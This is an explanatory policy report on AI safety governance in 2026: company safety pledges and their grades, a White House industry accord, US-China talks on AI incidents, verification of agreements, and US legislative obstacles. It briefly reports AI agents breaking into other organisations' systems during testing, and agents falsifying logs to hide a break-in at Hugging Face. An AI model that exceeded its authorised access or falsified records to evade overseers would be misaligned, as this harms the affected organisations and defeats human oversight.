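In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Its seven outside graders scored 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, which is a reason to treat the grades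 as opinions. The changes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic are easier to verify because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

Mistral, which got the lowest score, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. That may explain some of its low marks, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

| Company | 2023 White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
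|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | None published | D- |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

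The columns measure different things, so it is best to compare companies within each column. OpenAI and Anthropic rank highest in all three, which makes the ranking more believable. But they also publish a lot about safety, and publishing raises a company's score in all three studies.

### The accord of September 2026

Trump and six companies signed an accord at the White House on September 29. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Some sources use only half of this title. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while the White House's own post, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry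 Leaders* (2026), calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign, although both companies had made the 2023 and Seoul promises.

The accord has four layers of "controls and audits". It originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

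| Layer | What it involves | What the companies will do, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around hacking and biological and chemical threats | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal review team | Checking that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
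| External auditor | Assessing independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Overseeing the controls and receiving reports from the reviewers and auditors | "Aim to" hold a meeting to review compliance by January 31, 2027 |

The first layer also covers models that break into computer systems without permission. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

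Reports differ on how firm the text is. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as setting out what companies "should" do, while Republic World writes that it "mandates" the four layers. "Mandates" is too strong for a voluntary text with no penalty and no enforcer. But the signatories also committed themselves, ending the text with the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it.

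Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Duball, Trump told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to examine such complex models. Yet under the third layer, outside auditors are asked to do something very similar.

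Some of this would be new to most of the signatories. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia got zero for internal audit, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI got only 10% for outside review. OpenAI was the only one of the six with a clearly documented board committee for safety, which is probably enough to satisfy the fourth layer.

The accord is also easier to check than the 2023 promises. Anyone can ask on January 1 whether Meta has hired an auditor, but it's hard to say what counts as "protecting children". However, a company can meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who hasn't started work, and Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

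Auditing whether controls work "as intended" is also a narrow check, because the auditor may have to accept the company's own view of what they are intended to do. Suppose a company designs a filter to block only the most obvious requests for help with a chemical weapon. If the filter does that reliably, it works as intended, even though a determined user could easily get round it.

The companies plan to develop standards together, but the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Six auditors could therefore approve six quite different sets of controls. Under the published text, auditors report to the board committee, and the text includes no commitment by the company to make their findings public.

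### How well do governments keep theirs?

Governments get better marks than companies. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks how far each G7 member has complied with a selection of commitments from a summit. For each commitment, it normally gives a government +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial and -1 for none. It then averages the scores and converts the result to a percentage, so a government that partly kept every promise would get 50%.

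Kirton, who belongs to the group, puts the G7's compliance with its AI and quantum computing commitments at 74%, with the United States at 76%. On the group's usual scale, members that fully kept half their promises and partly kept the rest would score about that. For the commitments made in 2025 at Kananaskis, Canada, the average was 91% and the American score was 84%. The 2025 figure also includes other digital commitments, which may explain some of the difference.

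Kirton cites the figures as evidence that the G7 governs AI well. They suggest that leaders don't just forget what they have signed, but a score can also be high because the promises were easy to keep.

At Évian in June 2026, for example, the leaders asked their finance ministers to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks. The G7 could score 100% on that commitment if every minister attends one serious discussion. If the leaders had instead promised to pass laws on pre-release testing within a year, and four countries had done so while three did nothing, the G7 would score only 57%, even though developers in four countries would now have to let somebody test their models.

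Governments also get credit for things they were going to do anyway, just as the companies did in 2023. A president who already plans to fund AI research can promise at a summit to support it, and will have kept the promise by the following year.

Governments haven't always kept their harder promises. For example, ministers planned risk thresholds in Seoul but left them out in Paris.

### Can a promise become a law?

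Many critics object less to how well AI companies score on their commitments than to the companies setting the standards themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says the companies write the commitments, define the risks and choose the tests. The paper compares several ways of governing AI and finds that voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design. It rates them as failing on four of six measures and the EU AI Act as failing on none.

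Researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommend outside auditing and common standards to address the problems of self-governance. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, goes further and says that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

Defenders of voluntary promises reply that the promises let companies test measures before lawmakers make them compulsory. Mark Zuckerberg called the September accord "a start", and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. That won't happen soon at the federal level, since Trump opposes new AI legislation and Congress is deadlocked.

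Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and most of the Seoul signatories later did the same. Stelling and colleagues report that California's frontier AI law now requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A company could therefore be taken to court for breaking its own promise.

This is an improvement, but the law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that writes "we will pause training" risks a fine if it doesn't, so it has a reason to write "we may consider pausing" instead, which is much harder to violate. It is also unclear what a court would count as a violation.

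The EU's code of practice leaves less room for this because it sets criteria for what a framework must contain. Mistral, for example, never published the framework it promised in Seoul, and nobody could make it do so. But it has since signed the EU code, so the EU's AI Office can demand a framework that meets those criteria if Mistral has a model capable enough to fall under the code's safety chapter.

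## Why have the United States and China agreed so little on advanced AI?

The American and Chinese governments have authority over nearly all the leading AI developers, so any limit on how those developers build their most capable models needs both governments' consent. The EU's AI Office, for example, can't stop a developer in California or Hangzhou from training a model.

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to keep talking and to set up a way to warn each other about accidents. The American side says they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. They didn't agree on anything a developer must do before training or releasing a model.

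Whether the United States and China can agree on a subject seems to depend partly on how much each government would gain by secretly breaking the agreement, and on whether the other would notice. People often explain the lack of agreement by saying that the two countries are in a race. They are, but the race doesn't explain why they can agree on some subjects and not on others.

### What the presidents agreed

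The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, at the APEC summit in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A second round never took place. Nobody put it on the agenda after Trump returned to office in 2025, according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

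The Lima statement is about as close as the two countries have come to a shared rule on AI, since both presidents accepted it and it rules something out. But they only affirmed a need and did not oblige either country to act on it, and neither government can inspect the other's command systems to see what role software plays in them.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the AI talks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods and new boards for trade and investment, but doesn't mention AI. Four days after Trump left, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

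Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who represents the United States in talks with China on AI and trade, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", meaning groups such as terrorists and criminals.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Tim Cook of Apple were among the executives on the trip. Huang wasn't on the White House's original list of 16 business leaders and boarded the president's plane when it stopped in Alaska. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. But Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Chinese customs was still blocking those chips in September.

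On September 20, 2026, days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Chinese state news agency said only that the two men had talked about issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*).

By the end of the summit, the two governments had agreed to open a communication channel for incidents and hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries.

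The two governments use different names even for their talks. The White House says both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But the Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that executives from OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google attended the state dinner, and quotes US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". That slightly understates the outcome, given the incident channel, but the summit placed no new requirement on any of the companies represented at the dinner.

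Before the November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, he instead stressed that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*).

In the same interview, Bessent also said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The difference matters because a drone that picks its own target makes a military decision without launching a major operation. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would also have to decide how much a human must do, since an officer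 who approves a hundred targets a minute is only minimally involved.

Chinese state media quoted Xi in more general terms. He called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said at least minimal safeguards would be good. When a reporter asked what they would be, he said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

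Vladimir Putin joined the two presidents in Shenzhen for a three-way meeting. Officials had discussed AI in nuclear command systems and a possible joint statement against nuclear war, according to a South China Morning Post story relayed in Zerkalo.az's *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах*. The leaders declared that nuclear war must never be fought. But The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* describes nothing in the declaration about AI, and Putin said the text would not force anyone to comply.

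| Meeting | AI subjects | Industry | What the leaders agreed on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Nuclear weapons | None reported in the talks | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | "Guardrails", misuse by criminals and terrorists | Huang and Cook, among others, travelled with Trump | To hold talks between governments, by the Chinese account |
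| Washington, September 2026 | Incident warnings, risks and benefits | OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google at the state dinner | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Safeguards, human control, military use | None reported in the talks | Human involvement in military decisions, by the American account |

### Does the incident channel work yet?

Reuters' sources said in mid-November that the mechanism was not yet operational and that the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA (2026), the American government's international broadcaster. None of the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting described above reports that the mechanism has started since.

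A government may not know that an AI incident has happened until a company tells it. In this respect, a US-China AI hotline would differ from the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which some journalists and officials compare it to. Leaders using a nuclear hotline already know whether they have launched a missile.

Suppose that an American developer is testing a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and that they break into the network of a Chinese hospital. This isn't far-fetched. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models got into the platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, and Australia says that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. For a warning to reach Beijing in time, several things have to go right:

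1. The company has to notice the break-in and tell the US government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. The incident reports that California already requires go to the state, not to the officials who would be using the channel.
2. Officials have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. In that case, a break-in that only exposed patients' records might not count.
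3. Somebody competent has to answer at the other end. Triolo thinks this would take dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the countries' AI safety institutions. If the incident affected nuclear command systems, Melanie Sisson of Brookings would want word to reach both presidents quickly.
4. The Chinese have to believe that it was an accident.

The last step may be the hardest. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it's unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't carrying out a deliberate attack. A government that was attacking would have reason to call it an accident. The best evidence of an accident would be the developer's own records of the test, but sharing them might show a rival how the system works.

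The channel still has some use, because an early call from a known official is better than silence, even if the recipient is suspicious. But as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, nobody had said what kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Until the two governments settle those questions, the agreement obliges neither of them to call.

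### A game of restraint and racing

It's fairly easy to see why two rivals would agree to exchange warnings, but harder to see why they can't agree to limits that might make both of them safer. A simple game illustrates the problem.

Suppose each government can either restrain its developers, for example by keeping training runs below an agreed size, or let them race. The numbers below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and the American result comes first in each pair.

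| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by holding back too but 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true of China. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because a government that was certain the other would hold back would still do better by racing.

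Suppose the two governments sign an agreement not to race. If one races secretly, the other has a chance *q* of catching it, and getting caught brings a loss *L*, perhaps through sanctions. Racing alone is then worth 4 − *qL* on average, while keeping the agreement is worth 3. Each government has reason to keep the agreement only if *qL* is at least 1.

If *L* is 2, the chance of detection must be at least one in two. If the chance is only one in four, cheating is worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, and both governments will be tempted to cheat. A heavier penalty can make up for weak detection. If *L* is 4, a one-in-four chance is just enough. But it's hard to credibly threaten a nuclear power with a penalty that heavy.

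Now suppose there is no penalty and racing alone is worth only 2. The payoff could be that low if a model built in a hurry is likely to cause an accident that hurts its own country, or is likely to be stolen.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **The US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States now does better to restrain if China restrains (3 against 2), but it still does better to race if China races (1 against 0), so its best choice depends on what it expects China to do. If it thinks the chance that China will restrain is *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing if *p* is at least one half.

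In this second game, neither government wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its word. Each is only afraid of holding back while the other doesn't. Regular talks and advance notice of risky tests might be enough to reassure them. In the first game, reassurance achieves nothing, and each government needs a way to verify that the other is keeping the agreement.

Even perfect verification wouldn't remove the need for trust. Suppose cheating is always detected, and a government loses 2 if it cheats while its partner is restraining itself, and nothing otherwise. Racing alone in the first game is then worth 4 − 2 = 2, which turns the first game into the second. Each side would still need to think the other at least 50% likely to restrain itself before doing the same.

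Real governments also make this choice repeatedly, which should make cooperation easier, because a government that cheats this year can expect retaliation next year. The threat of retaliation helps much less if leaders think the race will have a final winner, as Trump seems to. "Whoever wins in AI, wins," he said in September, according to KBC's *US and China discuss AI safety plan ahead of Trump-Xi summit*.

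### Could either side check?

How well countries could detect violations depends on what the agreement limits. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so it is easier to detect than most software development. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes ten ways to check compliance. Some, such as studying satellite images, energy use or customs data, need no permission from the other country. Others require access to inspect data centres, chip factories and developers. The rest rely on the chips themselves, which could report where they are or how their owners use them.

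*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concluded that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI work by combining several largely independent methods, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and whistleblower programmes. But many of these technologies had yet to be built or tested against someone trying to defeat them.

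| What a government might check | What could help | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Who has advanced chips | Sales and customs records; chips that report their location | Smuggling; chips rented remotely in other countries; China's own chip production |
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images and energy use | A building looks much the same whatever its computers are doing |
| What a training run involves | Monitoring devices and records of computing use | Key devices unproven; some improvements need little computing power |
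| What a developer is doing inside | Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers | Each side would fear espionage |

Existing export controls give some idea of how hard it is to track chips. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China for years, yet Nvidia came under scrutiny this autumn over alleged smuggling. On November 16 the Commerce Department also had to tighten its rules on chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers could rent computing power without importing chips. Chips made in China are even harder for Washington to count. Fudan University estimates that they made up more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments in the Chinese market in 2025.

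China has its own reason to distrust checks that rely on hardware. American rules issued in January 2026 require H200 chips to pass through the United States for testing before they go to Chinese buyers, which, according to Fudan's analysis, heightened Chinese fears of tampering and "backdoors". If Beijing distrusts a chip that has spent a few days in an American laboratory, it is unlikely to welcome one designed to report on its owner. Engineers from both countries would probably need to be able to take apart and examine any monitoring device.

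Some promises are nearly impossible to verify. A stolen or secretly copied model fits on ordinary storage drives, which satellites can't detect. A developer can also make an existing model much better at a particular task, such as hacking, with far less computing power than it took to train. Nobody has a reliable way to confirm from abroad that a human took part in a military decision. Even California can't independently check what its own developers say about the models they use internally, and Beijing would have much less information.

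In the first game, *q* could be quite high for an agreement not to build data centres above a certain size, but would be close to zero for an agreement not to train models to hack. The governments worry most about what models can do, which they are least able to check.

### What each side says it fears

**The United States fears losing its lead.** In April Bessent said that American AI was only three to six months ahead of China's, according to the Miami Herald. If that is right, a violation of an agreement that went unnoticed for six months could eliminate that lead. Trump has largely dismissed calls to slow development, arguing that the country cannot lose its edge.

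American officials also suspect that China is already using American models to speed up its own AI development. In a memorandum, the White House accused foreign actors, mostly based in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models by training their own systems on those models' answers. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could reverse-engineer it and leap ahead.

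But the American lead is also the reason Washington is willing to talk. Bessent didn't think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, and he planned to put American best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Chan likewise thinks Trump's confidence gives him more room to approve talks.

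I doubt that negotiating from a lead in AI is a good way for the United States to get China to sign any agreement that limits development. If both countries froze their training at today's level, China would be agreeing to stay behind. If the limit let China catch up first, the United States would be giving up the lead that it says makes the talks possible.

The United States would limit even a successful dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the US government takes the same position at the UN and the G20.

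**China objects to export controls and closed groups.** China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November 16 chip rules, which came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. That same week, after the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains, Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase.

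The complaint has some force, because a country that asks a rival for restraint while trying to deprive it of the equipment it needs to compete can reasonably be suspected of using safety to hold it back. Stan reports that Beijing described the AI industry's own proposal to slow down as fearmongering. China also treated Anthropic's Mythos at first as American hype or an excuse to restrict access, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

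The H200 dispute shows that access alone wouldn't settle the matter. Trump said the Chinese hadn't bought the chips "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop their own. Fudan's analysis attributes the lack of purchases to the American conditions, which include the testing and giving the US government part of the sales revenue. Both explanations are probably partly true. According to Lee, Chinese AI companies want the computing power, but security officials don't want to depend on American technology.

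### Which narrow deals are within reach?

Few specialists expect a treaty. Chan calls a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But several think the two governments could do more about misuse and accidents, where racing ahead alone brings less advantage and the second game describes the situation better.

Lee thinks Mythos gave China a real incentive to negotiate. Beijing now worries that American companies could build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems remain exposed. An agreement on misuse and crisis communication would at least reduce the danger. Bessent says the Chinese have also become more worried about their own technology. "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are," he told Axios, as quoted in The News International's *U.S. proposes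 AI emergency alert system with China*. Bessent is describing the other side's thinking, so his account is weaker evidence than a Chinese statement would be.

I think an agreement on misuse would be harder to reach than its supporters suggest, because several leading Chinese companies release open-weight models. An agreement that kept dangerous models out of the wrong hands would require Beijing to stop some of those releases. Open models have won Chinese companies many foreign users, so China would give up much more than American developers, who mostly sell access to closed models.

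Triolo suggests in the DigiChina forum that Washington should at least consider helping China use such models defensively, to protect critical infrastructure. In principle, this would address the Chinese worry that Lee describes. But the Trump administration took months to decide which allies could have Mythos-class models, and a tool that finds flaws in a Chinese power grid could also be used to find them in an American one.

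Accidents are a better starting point for talks, because a warning requires little of either country and neither gains from mistaking a runaway program for an attack. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before a crisis comes. They have not yet formed one. The dialogue that began in Geneva in 2024 lapsed after one meeting, when the American presidency changed hands.

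Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is more pessimistic. He thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. The military understanding that Bessent announced in November goes somewhat further, but it does little to refute McGuire because neither government has had to change anything it does.

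Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree there on what counts as an incident and name the officials who would use the channel on each side, without settling their dispute over chips.

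## How do domestic law and politics keep leaders from binding commitments?

If the G20 leaders agreed in Miami that developers must give a government body access to each frontier model for 45 days before release, that agreement alone would not require American companies to do anything. A president can commit the United States to other governments in several ways, but generally can't impose a new duty on private companies without Congress, which hasn't passed a safety law for frontier AI.

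Politics keeps US leaders from making binding commitments far more than law does. The Constitution makes treaties hard to ratify, but a president and a Congress that both wanted the 45-day rule could overcome most of the legal obstacles. President Trump doesn't want it, and the members of Congress who want a similar rule can't agree on the details.

### What makes an American promise binding?

Under US law, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. Presidents therefore often sign executive agreements, which don't need that vote. An executive agreement can still bind the country under international law, but if it rests only on the president's own authority, the next president can usually abandon it as quickly as it was made. Barack Obama used an executive agreement to join the Paris climate agreement. Donald Trump withdrew from it, Joe Biden rejoined,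 and Trump withdrew again.

Congress can also approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law, as it does with most trade deals. This takes a majority in each house and is harder to undo.

Even a ratified treaty may not bind companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that the United States had an obligation under international law but wouldn't enforce it in American courts, because neither the treaties nor any act of Congress had made it domestic law. A 45-day rule with fines and a paid staff of testers would almost certainly need a statute.

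### From summit text to legal duty

The rule could fail at any of these points:

1. **The summit.** One objecting government can turn "must" into "aim to". The leaders also have to define "release", or a company could use a model internally for months before the 45 days mattered.
2. **The international agreement.** Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes as well if every senator voted. The president could avoid this vote with an executive agreement, but he would still need a statute.
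3. **The committee.** The chair of the relevant committee can decline to take up the bill.
4. **The Senate floor.** Opponents can keep a debate going unless 60 senators vote to end it, so Democrats would need four Republicans.
5. **The House and the president.** The House has to pass the same text, and the president has to accept it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats, about 31 short of that if everyone votes.
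6. **The testing body.** Officials have to write detailed rules and hire people who can test a model in 45 days. CAISI may be too small to do this for every frontier model.
7. **The courts.** A developer can sue, for example by arguing that officials have gone beyond the statute, and a judge may suspend the rule in the meantime.
8. **The other countries.** Each has its own version of this process. If Japan's parliament settles on 30 days, the two countries have similar laws but not a shared rule.

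In practice, American proposals of this kind haven't got past the fourth step.

### How one senator can stop a bill

Senators can avoid the slow ordinary procedure by asking for unanimous consent to pass a bill at once. As with the UN's silence procedure, a single objection is enough to block the request.

On September 29, 2026, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The bill would have required frontier developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would also have had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. The board could have set enforceable technical standards.

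Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of different state laws, and he warned against legislating in haste.

Two weeks earlier, two Republican senators had clashed over a bill requiring developers of advanced AI to build in a "kill switch", which the companies themselves would control. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that such an open-ended requirement could reach search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected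 as another delay.

These objections don't show that either bill lacked a majority. Senators often ask for unanimous consent knowing that someone will refuse, because the request draws attention to a bill and makes opponents explain themselves. Both bills could still have gone through committee after the objections.

Cruz had been working on his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the morning of Warner's request that those talks had stalled. Warner also had reservations about that bill, telling Reuters in *'I'm not a doomer'* that much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened, when the country needed a way to prevent them.

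Their disagreement is partly about substance. A senator who mainly fears an unsafe release will want testers to see the model beforehand, while one who worries more about officials abusing their power will want judges involved or duties that begin only after something goes wrong. But House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had lunch at the White House that day as six companies signed Trump's voluntary accord, didn't commit to any legislation.

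### The quarrel over state laws

Pre-emption occurs when federal law displaces state laws. Congress can set a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in place.

California requires developers to report incidents within 15 days, and New York requires it within 72 hours. A federal limit of 30 days, the ordinary deadline in Warner's bill, would override both if Congress made it a ceiling on state rules. If Congress made it a floor, both state deadlines would remain, and a developer operating in New York would still have only 72 hours.

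The technology industry wants one national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is reasonable for broad AI laws but weaker for frontier safety laws like California's, whose heaviest duties fall only on large developers.

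Opponents of a federal ceiling on state AI rules fear that Congress will block those rules and put little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House also opposed a frontier safety bill in Utah, calling it "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader. The bill, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

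The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The bill includes mandatory incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

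In return, states could no longer impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. On November 19, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a floor that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

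A floor might well make the bill stronger, but Trahan would lose some of the Republican and industry support she needs to get it through the Senate and past Trump. Foreign governments that matched a federal floor would share a rule with Washington, but companies could still face different requirements in California or New York.

As of early December, lawmakers haven't agreed on pre-emption or on whether to create a Senate AI committee, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Some still hope to act before the new Congress meets in January. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants to pass a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems slowed or shut down.

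Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but as introduced, it might not cover that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

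### Could the companies slow down together?

Developers could try to agree on limits among themselves while Congress argues, but they would risk violating American antitrust law. The issue became urgent on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow development of its most capable models so that safety research could catch up.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* divides the proposal into three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuing access to its internal systems, a step Anthropic promised to take alone. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. For instance, they might require a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain rate to pass particular safety tests before anyone develops it further. Third, the arrangement would extend to other countries, with inspections.

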